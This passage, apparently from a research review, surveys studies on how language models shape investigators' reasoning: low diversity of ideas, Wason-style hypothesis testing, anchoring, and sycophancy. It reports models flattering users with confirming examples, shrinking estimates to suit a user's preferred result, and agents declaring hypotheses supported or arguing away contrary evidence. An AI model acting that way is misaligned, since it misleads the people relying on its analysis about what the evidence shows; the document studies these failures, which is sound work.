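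Within a single session, however, GPT-4o's ideas were no less varied than one person's, and each further idea from either added about one new category. Sessions resembled each other more than people did, starting with the first idea. The first ideas of ten people covered about 14 of the 28 categories on average, while those of ten sessions covered fewer than 9. People start from their own jobs and hobbies, whereas every session starts from the same model. If the same holds for explanations, an analyst who asks the model for ten will get a reasonably varied list, but ten analysts who each ask for one will get much the same answer.

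Terwiesch and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-4o for one idea per session. Diversity (one minus average similarity) was 0.45, compared with 0.68 for ideas drawn from long lists and 0.77 for the students.

It isn't clear that newer models give more varied ideas. In the same study, most models released up to early 2025 gave more varied lists than the original GPT-4, though o3-mini gave less varied ones and proposed many desk organisers. But when Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment in August 2026 with a much newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, the first ideas from ten sessions covered only about 4 categories. These results don't really conflict, because the first concerns long lists and the second concerns opening answers. Deng's team measured the situation of an investigator who asks once and works from the first reply.

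### Letting the model lead

People who use a model can also add their own ideas, and how much they add depends on how the work is arranged. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which 486 people in Britain had to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. In the model-led group, each person typed an idea of up to ten words, GPT-4.1 developed it into a full proposal, and the person could edit the result. In the question group, GPT-4.1 offered analogies from other fields and then asked questions, and the person developed the idea. A third group received suggestions, a fourth had an ordinary chatbot, and a fifth worked without a model.

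Four raters from a carmaker's innovation department scored the model-led ideas highest, at an average of 3.11, compared with 2.96 for the question group and 2.68 for people working alone. The model-led ideas were also the most alike. The researchers measured how far each idea's embedding lay from the average of the others in its group, and found 0.309 for the model-led group, 0.343 for people working alone and 0.379 for the question group.

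The ordinary chatbot group scored 0.378, so using a model does not necessarily make people's ideas more alike. Maier and colleagues suspect that some participants in this group drifted from the task, which would inflate the score. The group's ideas were no better than those of people working alone.

The researchers also read a random sample of 20 conversations from each of the four groups that used a model. In the model-led sample, 90 percent of people accepted the rewrite without developing it further. Most people in the question sample added something substantial, but the question group rated the work's mental demands at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 in the model-led group. A busy investigator may well prefer to let the model lead because it takes less effort.

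In a second experiment, 640 people came up with products for students. The question group's ideas were again more varied than ideas the model had rewritten in a single step. But Maier and colleagues also tested a model-led version in which people chose among the model's proposals over several rounds, and those ideas were about as varied as the question group's. The loss of variety may therefore come mostly from accepting one finished answer. The equivalent in a model-led inquiry would be asking the model for an explanation and editing the paragraph it returns.

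### From ideas to explanations

An investigator needs the true explanation to be on the list of hypotheses, so a narrower list is an improvement if the model leaves out only false explanations. Strange explanations are usually false, whereas a strange product idea that nobody buys does no harm. Even among product ideas, some of the human variety may have little value. In the MBA experiment, the further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product.

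*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers asked 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models to predict what distinguishes academic papers that discuss racial or gender inequality. They supplied 13 features, such as the paper's discipline and the estimated share of female authors. Each person or model selected the five most predictive features, gave the direction of each relationship, selected three pairs of features likely to matter in combination, and wrote a theory to explain the choices. The researchers scored the choices against patterns that machine learning had found in tens of thousands of papers. A perfect match scored 1, and random guessing would average 0.

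Individually, the models did as well as or better than the scientists on most tasks. For single features, the models averaged 0.42 on race and 0.62 on gender, compared with 0.41 and 0.58 for the scientists. For pairs of features, the models scored 0.40 on race, compared with 0.13 for the scientists, and both groups scored near zero on gender.

As a group, the models were much more uniform than the scientists. In every condition, a clustering program put at least 92 percent of the models' theories into a single dense cluster, but never more than 32 percent of the scientists' theories. The scientists' theories were also about 2.4 times as far from their group's average. These figures come from embeddings, so part of the gap may reflect wording. But the choice of features doesn't depend on wording, and the scientists' choices were also 86 percent more varied on average. On race, the scientists'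 combined choices of single features scored 0.58 and the models' 0.48, although individual scientists and models had scored about the same.

Despite their variety, both the scientists and the models had shared blind spots. Both groups tended to look for racial predictors of papers about race and gender-related predictors of papers about gender. Only 18 of the 98 contributors chose the share of female authors as a predictor of whether a paper discussed race, and only 6 chose the share of Asian authors as a predictor of whether a paper discussed gender, though each was among the strongest predictors. A few contributors avoided this pattern, which can help a team if the others listen to them.

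Li and colleagues then showed the results to the scientists and the models and invited both to revise their theories. The models revised theirs more, but the size of their revisions had little to do with how wrong they had been, and their revised theories all stayed in one cluster. An investigator who gives a model new evidence may therefore get an explanation that looks quite different but comes from the same narrow range.

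Independent raters preferred the models' theories without knowing who had written each one. More elaborate theories tended to get higher ratings but didn't predict any better. In a model-led inquiry, a reviewer may therefore mistake a detailed explanation for a well-supported one.

The study covers one subject, and its benchmark is a set of correlations, which are not necessarily causal. The researchers supplied the 13 features, so contributors never had to come up with possible factors themselves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this format may have favoured the models.

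### When the model knows what the investigator doesn't

Medicine allows a more direct test, because doctors routinely write a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, and researchers can check whether the right condition is on it. According to *Green Shielding* (2026), a study of medical answers from language models, clinicians tend to commit to a few leading possibilities, while models give longer lists. Rewording the prompts in neutral terms made the models' lists more selective, so the number of hypotheses a doctor gets depends partly on how the doctor words the question.

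Longer lists can contain the right answer more often. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* describes a trial in which 20 clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from published reports. Some had AMIE, a model optimised for diagnostic reasoning, as well as search engines and standard references. Their top ten diagnoses included the right one in 51.7 percent of cases, compared with 44.4 percent for clinicians who had only the search engines and references and 36.1 percent for clinicians working unaided. AMIE on its own reached 59.1 percent, so clinicians who used it must sometimes have left out a correct diagnosis that the model could supply.

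*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, against 32.4 percent for those without. One patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Of the students with a model, 85.3 percent put it first, while none of the 34 without one did. Some of those 34 may have listed it lower down, but any variety in their thinking didn't lead them to the right conclusion.

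Doctors don't always benefit from having a model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little.

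These medical results are good evidence that a model can supply an explanation an investigator would have missed. But the patients had recognised diseases, which medical texts describe at length. A model is probably most useful when the missing explanation is well documented and the investigator doesn't know it. It is likely to help less when the explanation depends on local facts nobody has written down, such as a private agreement between the pump factory and a rival customer.

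### Getting the variety back

Investigators can recover much of the lost variety by changing how they prompt the model. Deng and colleagues told each session to answer as a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding or an award-winning ink chemist. The sessions then covered 208 combinations of categories, the same number as the people had. Sessions given personas based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs covered only 164, perhaps because the model associates such people with similar ideas.

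With ordinary personas, each session became narrower after its first idea. The researchers corrected for this by having the model draft short titles and revise them to be bolder and more distinct before writing out the ideas. With both personas and this procedure, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, while 83 people covered 196. A similar drafting procedure didn't help the human participants.

Terwiesch and colleagues also found that random personas raised the diversity of GPT-4o's ideas to 0.76, close to the students' 0.77. Mixing ideas from four companies' models worked equally well. When a student chose the problem and the model found a new solution, diversity was 0.74. Asking the model to make its ideas bolder, and then bolder again, reduced diversity to 0.58, and many of the products became scented. Asking for more ideas helped, but slowly, and some of the students' ideas had no close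 match even among 1,000 from GPT-4o.

The pump buyer's analyst could try this in a few minutes by running separate sessions as a haulage manager, a bearing salesman, an insurance assessor and a buyer at a competing firm. The competing buyer seems quite likely to suggest the rival customer. The exercise is worth doing even if most of the new suggestions are poor, because a false explanation wastes little more than the time it takes to check.

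It is not yet clear how well these methods work for explanations. The persona experiments measured the variety of product ideas, a task with no true answer, so they did not test whether more variety helps find one. Mixing models may also help less with explanations than it did with products, because the theories in Li and colleagues' study clustered together even though they came from 25 different models.

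These comparisons may also overstate the range of explanations that a real team of investigators would consider. Deng's participants were 99 people recruited online, who worked separately and had little in common. Analysts in one intelligence service have similar training and read the same files, so they are more likely to overlook the same explanations. A model given varied prompts might well generate more possibilities than a group of such analysts, but none of these experiments compared the two.

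## How a conversation can confirm the investigator's first guess

A long list of hypotheses does little to help an investigator who settles on one early and asks only about that one. The pump buyer's analyst may write down five explanations and still spend the afternoon asking a language model for evidence of a bearing shortage, and the model will usually find some. Psychologists have studied this way of asking questions since 1960, using a simple game that shows where it goes wrong.

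### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason told people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted. Most people soon guessed something like "numbers going up by two", tried triples such as 6-8-10 and heard "yes" every time. Many became confident of a wrong rule. The true rule was any three increasing numbers, so every triple going up by two fitted it. People could discover their mistake only by trying a triple that broke their guessed rule, such as 2-4-7, and hearing "yes".

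*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results before repeating his task with language models. Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 announced the right rule at their first attempt and 21 eventually found it. Those 6 had tried, on average, about 1.8 triples that broke their current guess for each one that fitted it. People whose first announcement was wrong had tried about one triple that broke their guess for every four that fitted it.

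Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this habit the positive test strategy, which means testing cases where one expects a "yes". They argued that it differs from confirmation bias because a positive test can prove a guess wrong. Suppose the guess is "going up by two" and the true rule is "consecutive even numbers". Trying 1-3-5 gets a "no", which refutes the guess. A triple that doesn't go up by two could not have refuted it. If the true rule is "three even numbers", the error can be exposed either by a triple that fits the guess or by one that doesn't. Positive tests can't expose the error when every triple that fits the guess also fits the true rule, as in Wason's game.

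In ordinary investigations, positive testing is often the better choice. Suppose a company has 1,000 suppliers, of which 50 will miss a delivery this year. An analyst's rule of thumb names 50 suppliers and is right about 30 of them. Checking a named supplier exposes an error 20 times in 50, or 40 percent of the time. Checking one of the other 950 exposes an error 20 times in 950, or about 2 percent of the time. In general, if a share *p* of all cases has the property and the guess picks out the same share, a positive test is this many times as likely to refute the guess as a negative one:

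(1 − p) ÷ p = 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19

Klayman and Ha thought that most real hypothesis testing concerns uncommon things, such as a rare disease, where this ratio is high. They advised running whichever test is most likely to prove the guess wrong. This is hard because an investigator usually can't tell beforehand whether a guess is too narrow.

### Agreement that looks like evidence

Wason's participants chose their own triples, and the experimenter only answered yes or no. A chatbot may also choose the examples. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how this affects a person who has no confirmation bias and revises every belief exactly as Bayes' theorem requires.

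The person sees some initial data, picks a hypothesis, and tells the chatbot. The more probable a hypothesis seems, the more likely the person is to pick it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and take its next example from the real world. As such examples accumulate, the person would come to favor the hypothesis that best predicts them, and so approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead produces the kind of example the person would see if the hypothesis were true. The person doesn't know this and treats the example as independent evidence.

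Batista and Griffiths proved that such an example brings no progress on average. If *d₀* is the initial data, *d₁* the chatbot's example and *h* any hypothesis, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average covers all the guesses the person might make and all the examples the chatbot might return. It comes out this way because the chatbot's examples depend only on what the person already believes, so they add no information about the world. But each person keeps receiving examples that fit one guess and grows steadily surer of it. A group who began unsure would end up very sure, but no more of them would be right than before.

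A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a false, narrow rule allows 10 triples and the true, wide rule allows 100, including those 10. The person starts with even odds and assumes that the chatbot picks triples at random from whatever the true rule allows. Any one of the 10 shared triples then has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the wide one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. After three confirming triples, the odds on the false rule are

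1 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to 1

This arithmetic would be correct if the triples were random, because three random triples from the wide rule would all be among the 10 that fit the narrow rule only once in 1,000 times. But a chatbot that picks examples to suit the guess produces this result every time, whichever rule is true. Someone who knew how it was choosing would use a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds would stay even.

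None of the three triples is false, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing. Similarly, because the pump buyer's analyst asked about bearings, a model could give the analyst accurate reports of a rise in bearing prices, a delayed bearing shipment and a bearing maker's profit warning.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a cruder chatbot, which reports whatever will most raise the user's belief in what they just said, whether or not the report is true. A user who happens to voice the false answer gets support for it and can become nearly certain of it over enough rounds, even though the chatbot doesn't steer towards any particular answer. Both models assume the user believes the chatbot is impartial. An investigator who expects some flattery would discount the examples, though it is hard to know by how much.

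### The experiment with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people, who played a version of Wason's game online with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the true rule this time was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them a new triple. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions across five groups.

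| Group | How the chatbot chose its triples | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the true rule but break the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | As it liked, while praising the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

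Confidence moved the other way, rising between the first and last rounds by an average of 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 in the default group. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and 56.8 in the random group. More than nine in ten people in the confirming group never found the rule, yet their confidence in their answers still rose by an average of 10.5 points. Among people in the disconfirming group who never found it, confidence fell by 15.8 points.

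The confidence results are strong, but the discovery results are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming groups, which the theory most directly concerns, was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The default group did significantly worse than the disconfirming group, but barely (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test). Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming groups were statistically equivalent, but their margin for equivalence was 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default group's entire discovery rate. The convincing difference is between the random and default groups, at 23.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0).

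Random triples helped more than triples chosen to contradict the guess, probably because one random triple can rule out several wrong rules. For example, 48-12-90 shows that neither order nor spacing matters, while a disconfirming triple such as 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but not "increasing even numbers". An investigator may therefore learn more from a fair sample of the evidence than from a model's counterarguments to each guess.

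In the random group, 16.1 percent of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group, perhaps because confusing examples are tiresome. This difference could have distorted the confidence figures somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain the gap in discovery. Even if 16 percent of the random group had left without a final guess and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25 percent. The large fall in confidence isn't purely a good sign, since almost a third of those who finished in the random group had the right answer and some of them may have doubted it.

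The typical participant spent 5.4 minutes on the task for $1.10, with nothing at stake. The chatbot also chose all the data. A participant who guessed "going up by two" would have learned a lot by proposing 1-3-5 and hearing "no", but participants couldn't propose their own sequences. An analyst who questions a model about bearings can also phone a bearing maker, who doesn't know which answer the analyst prefers. The experiment therefore applies most to inquiries in which the model supplies nearly all of the evidence, such as when an agent searches and the investigator reads the result.

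According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), training models simply to agree less could also weaken useful revision, because sycophancy and useful revision draw on partly overlapping components inside a model. An analyst who tells the model that the strike ended yesterday wants it to take this into account, but doesn't want it to adopt a hunch about the press. Instructions meant to counter agreement have to distinguish new facts from hunches.

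### Do models test their own guesses?

An agent that runs an inquiry by itself can favor its own first guess. Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven models on versions of Wason's game, giving them up to 45 rounds to find a hidden rule such as "all odd". With ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6 percent for the small Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning switched off, to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model tried more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that didn't, and the models that more often tried triples that didn't fit tended to find the rule more often.

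Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, raised success rates without improving the tests. With it, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent, but its ratio of triples that broke its guessed rule to triples that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The model apparently made better use of each answer even though its tests were more one-sided.

The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to take a property of its last triple and try the reverse. "Dual-Goal" asks for two rules, one for triples labelled DAX and one for all the others, which are labelled MED. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which these labels greatly improved people's success, although the participants tried even fewer triples that broke their main guess. Instead, they ran positive tests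 of the second rule, which served the same purpose. In the six models that used extended reasoning, the two instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 percent. Without extended reasoning, the results were mixed, and Dual-Goal slightly reduced success.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained the habit into Qwen3 models by fine-tuning them on games played under the Think-in-Opposites instruction. The models then did better even without the instruction, both at Wason's game and at a different game about working out which objects switch on a machine. With up to five retries on a set of hard mathematics problems, the fine-tuned 8B model solved 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for the original. The 32B model's gains in mathematics were too small to be significant.

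*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with words, partly because the original task probably appears in models' training text. A model might be given "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to find the rule "animals", although "vertebrates" also fits all three. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75 percent of games, and only 27 percent of its tests were positive. Among models without extended reasoning, 66 to 82 percent of tests were positive, and the best of these models solved 41 percent of games. Even after the researchers controlled for differences between models, games with more positive testing were more likely to end in failure, so the pattern isn't only due to stronger models doing everything better.

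In games they lost, models often switched to guesses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92 percent of its failures. A reviewer reading an agent's log could treat a sudden switch to superficial patterns as a warning.

Klayman and Ha's argument limits what these scores mean. Both benchmarks were designed to favour hidden rules broader than the first guess, where negative tests are useful. Bertolazzi and colleagues confirmed that nearly every model's current guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns. A good score therefore shows that a model can look beyond a narrow guess, but not that it would switch to positive tests when looking for one faulty supplier among a thousand. Newer models are already in use and may well score higher.

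### Evidence that an agent finds and sets aside

Even a good test doesn't help if the agent ignores the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by agents working on scientific tasks, such as identifying the ions in a solution. In 68 percent of the transcripts, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis but never designed a test for it. The agent revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26 percent.

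These percentages need careful interpretation, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and some results in a routine procedure don't matter much. Agents ignored evidence more often in routine procedures (82 percent) than in tasks that required real hypothesis testing (60 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps and was also one of the three models studied, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Even so, 60 percent is a poor figure for tasks that depend on using the evidence.

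In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) changed the data so that they didn't have to interpret transcripts. For 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, they prepared versions of each dataset in which the evidence for the right answer was missing or pointed to a different answer. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 percent with no data. In just 41 percent of cases, an agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

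In one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". The answer is correct biology, and a human biologist might also trust the textbook over a strange dataset, but should report that the data couldn't settle the question. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent on ten of the tasks. The agents could evidently read the data, but what they already knew competed with it. This is most dangerous for an investigator when a case departs from the usual pattern. For example, a model that has learned that old presses break may keep blaming the press after the factory's records have ruled it out.

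An agent can also raise the right objection and then argue it away. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running deepseek-v4-pro that declared a hypothesis refuted because no model passed 85 percent accuracy on data the agent had generated itself. In its report, the agent considered whether the artificial data might be harder than real data and called this plausible. It then dismissed the possibility with three irrelevant arguments, even though an earlier version of its data had produced 100 percent accuracy. A reviewer who checked only that the report had a section on alternative explanations would have been reassured.

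### Capable models that bend to the request

An inquiry can go wrong because the model can't find the answer, or because something other than the evidence determines its answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) defines intelligence as the ability to reach correct conclusions, and integrity as the stability of those conclusions when the user hints at a preferred result and nothing else changes.

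They measured both with invented data on prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger. Because they had created the data, they knew the truth: after the merger, prices rose by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and not at all in three others. Fourteen models analysed the data under three requests. The neutral one began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The others began "I want to show that" prices rose, or that they did not. Most models ran each request 30 times. To score integrity, Allen and Peterson calculated how much of the estimated effect disappeared when the user wanted none:

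(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

If a model estimates a 4 percent rise when asked neutrally and a 1 percent rise under pressure, its estimate has shrunk by three quarters. The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were among those whose estimates shrank most. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model able to analyse data in many defensible ways also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants, and may be better at detecting what that answer is.

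One can object that a user who says "I want to show" is giving an instruction, like a lawyer who asks an assistant for the case against a price rise and expects a one-sided brief. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could choose its emphasis to suit the user without changing the estimates, which seems right whenever someone will treat the output as a finding. The claimed trade-off is less secure because it is based on fourteen models. The integrity score also covers pressure in only one direction and becomes erratic when a model's neutral estimate is close to zero. The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell whether an analyst with the same employer and data would have resisted the pressure better.

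Later work distinguishes between hinting at a result and ordering one. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the analysis 20 times under each set of instructions. When told that they were researchers who believed in the effect, the agents changed some of their methods, but their estimates barely changed. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 4, up from 3. Both increases could easily be chance.

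An explicit instruction to select the results that best matched the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code, whose verdicts in favour rose from 2 out of 20 to 18, while Codex's rose from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates still barely changed. Under this instruction, 12 of its 20 plans contained no rule for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs then declared the hypothesis supported. Someone who checked only the calculations would have found little wrong, so a reviewer also needs to check whether the numbers support the conclusion, preferably using a rule the agent wrote down before seeing them.

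Asking for harsh criticism doesn't remove the problem. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of statistical results with four different requests and collected 480 replies, which another model judged. When the data contained a real effect and the user asked for a neutral description, the model got the main conclusion right in all 30 replies. When the user asked it to be "as brutally critical as possible", it got the conclusion wrong in 29 of 30, usually by doubting a sound result because of its sample size or because its effects looked suspiciously regular. For one set of results, the model drew no wrong conclusions in 120 replies across all four requests. In that set, an apparent effect failed a robustness check, and the summary stated the failure outright, which left the model little room for interpretation.

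Asking a model for criticism can therefore be as uninformative as asking it for agreement. An analyst who asks a model to argue against the bearing hypothesis should give weight only to objections that can be checked.

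## Whether the model's first answer anchors human judgement

A model can influence an investigator by answering first, even without flattery. Suppose the pump buyer's analyst expects deliveries to resume in 40 days, then asks a model, which estimates 80. The analyst reconsiders and reports 70. The model's answer moved the analyst's estimate by 30 days, but whether that was too far depends on how good the model's estimates are.

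### Measuring the pull of advice

Psychologists measure this pull with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

For the analyst, that is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, points out that the formula divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate.

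People may not treat a model's advice very differently from a person's. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that participants put a weight of 0.65 on advice from a company's AI system, 0.55 on advice from a personal AI and 0.55 on advice from a human expert. The confidence intervals overlap so widely that the differences may be due to chance.

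The right weight depends on how accurate the two sides are. Suppose that neither the analyst nor the model leans towards long or short estimates, and that their errors are independent. If *a* is the typical size of the analyst's error and *m* the typical size of the model's, the weight that gives the most accurate combined estimate is

best weight = a² ÷ (a² + m²)

An analyst who is typically off by 20 days, with a model typically off by 10, should give the model's answer a weight of 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. The analyst who moved from 40 to 70 used a weight of 0.75, which is slightly too low. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* also gives 0.5 as generally rational for honest, independent advice. If the model is typically off by 40 days, the best weight falls to 0.2, and 0.75 is far too high. So a high weight doesn't prove bias, because it is correct to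 follow a more accurate adviser.

### Telling anchoring from justified trust

The clearest test of anchoring uses an irrelevant number. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25 percent, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45 percent. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study in which legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence, and chose longer sentences after higher throws. In the paper's own test, an AI model called Jev received a dice total followed by a fixed shoplifting case, and its sentences also shifted with the total.

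Anchoring on a model's answer is much harder to prove than anchoring on a random number, because the model's answer usually carries some information. The economist Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this argument against a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues. The researchers had online workers predict whether students would pass a class while seeing a statistical model's prediction. They told the workers that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases consistent with that figure. In the main task, they reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58 percent. Workers with 25 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers with 10, and the researchers took this to mean that extra time reduces anchoring.

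Collins objects that the workers had good reason to follow the model. Suppose a worker is right 60 percent of the time without help and makes errors independently of the model's. When the two disagree on a pass-or-fail question, exactly one of them is right. With a model that is 85 percent accurate, the odds that it is the model are

(0.85 × 0.40) ÷ (0.15 × 0.60) = 0.34 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 3.8

so the model wins about 79 percent of disagreements. At its true accuracy of 58 percent, it would win only 48 percent. A worker who believed the experimenters should nearly always have given way, and a worker who knew the truth should have trusted their own judgement slightly more.

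In a second experiment, people assisted by the model did worse than people working alone on cases the model got wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues counted as harm from anchoring. But they did markedly better on cases it got right. Arrangements that made assisted people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

To test for anchoring, researchers need to establish what people would have judged without the model's advice, include cases where the advice is right as well as wrong, and tell people truthfully how reliable it is. If people aren't told how reliable the advice is, there is no standard for how much they should have relied on it. Researchers can also keep the advice the same and vary only when people see it. If the advice shifts judgements more when it comes first, its reliability can't explain the difference.

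Everett, Bunning and colleagues came close to this design in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which tested 70 clinicians with a customised GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75 percent on diagnostic cases with ordinary reference material, 85 percent when they saw the model's analysis first and 82 percent when they saw it after giving their own. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the researchers planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one.

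The model itself did seem to be anchored by the clinician's answers. Everett and colleagues told it to analyse each case independently, but it could see those answers when the clinician went first. In 48 percent of a sample of those cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses, compared with 3 percent when the model went first. An analyst who types in a theory and asks for a second opinion may therefore get an answer that largely repeats the theory.

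### Unchecked answers and searches that stop early

Researchers often use "anchoring" for any case in which a person follows a model, but these cases involve quite different mistakes. If a model estimates 80 days, an anchored analyst adjusts the estimate but stays too close to 80, while an analyst with automation bias copies the figure into the report unchanged.

Ending the search early is a separate problem, because even someone who checks carefully can do it. Suppose the model proposes a bearing shortage, and the analyst phones two bearing makers, who both confirm that supplies are tight. The analyst then stops without phoning the rival customer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a warning from aviation research that people with automated cues are less likely to look for other diagnostic information. Investigators often keep searching because they recognise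 that they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit this, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy.

Most experiments record only the final answer, so they can't separate these mistakes. Collins makes this point about Rastogi's data, which show only whether a worker disagreed with the model. The distinction matters because a rule that analysts must verify every claim would catch the copied "80 days" but would not help the analyst who verified the shortage and then stopped.

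### Experts labelling documents

Sorting documents by topic is closer to an investigator's daily work than guessing percentages. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India, first by listing the topics. Two experts worked alone and found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The other two received GPT-4's list of 22 topics and produced a joint list of 12, mostly by grouping and deleting the model's suggestions.

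All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five had no counterpart in GPT-4's list, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it came up in only 6 percent of the material. An investigator needs to keep rare topics like this, since the decisive clue may appear only once in a file.

In the second stage, each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with the model's labels filled in and one without. The experts' agreement with the model was 43.9 percent without its labels and 71.5 percent with them, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance. Their average speed rose from 96 words a minute without the labels to 225 with them.

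Choi and colleagues left one expert out of the speed calculation because of interruptions, and that expert had worked faster without the suggestions. Including all four experts would cut the gain in speed to about 64 percent. The rise in agreement is ambiguous because nobody knew the correct labels. The experts may have copied the model's mistakes, or its suggestions may have included topics they would have missed.

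*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with six analysts, tested whether a warning reduces anchoring. The analysts labelled improvement plans written by American school principals. They labelled some plans alone, some with a model's suggestions, and some with suggestions plus an instruction to be sceptical of them because of possible anchoring. Agreement with the model was 55 percent when analysts worked alone and 73 percent when they saw suggestions, and the warning lowered it only to 71 percent.

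The analysts also agreed more with each other when they had suggestions, with agreement rising from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that increase probably came from everyone having seen the same labels, so it does not necessarily mean the work was more reliable.

This time the suggestions didn't save significant time. Akter and colleagues also found no significant change in how often analysts assigned any of the 13 topics, so the suggestions may have affected which paragraphs received a label more than the overall frequency of each topic. But that stage had six analysts and 12 plans, so the study couldn't rule out fairly large changes. For one common topic, which unaided analysts found in about 20 percent of passages, the margin of error was roughly 13 percentage points either way.

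### Cognitive surrender

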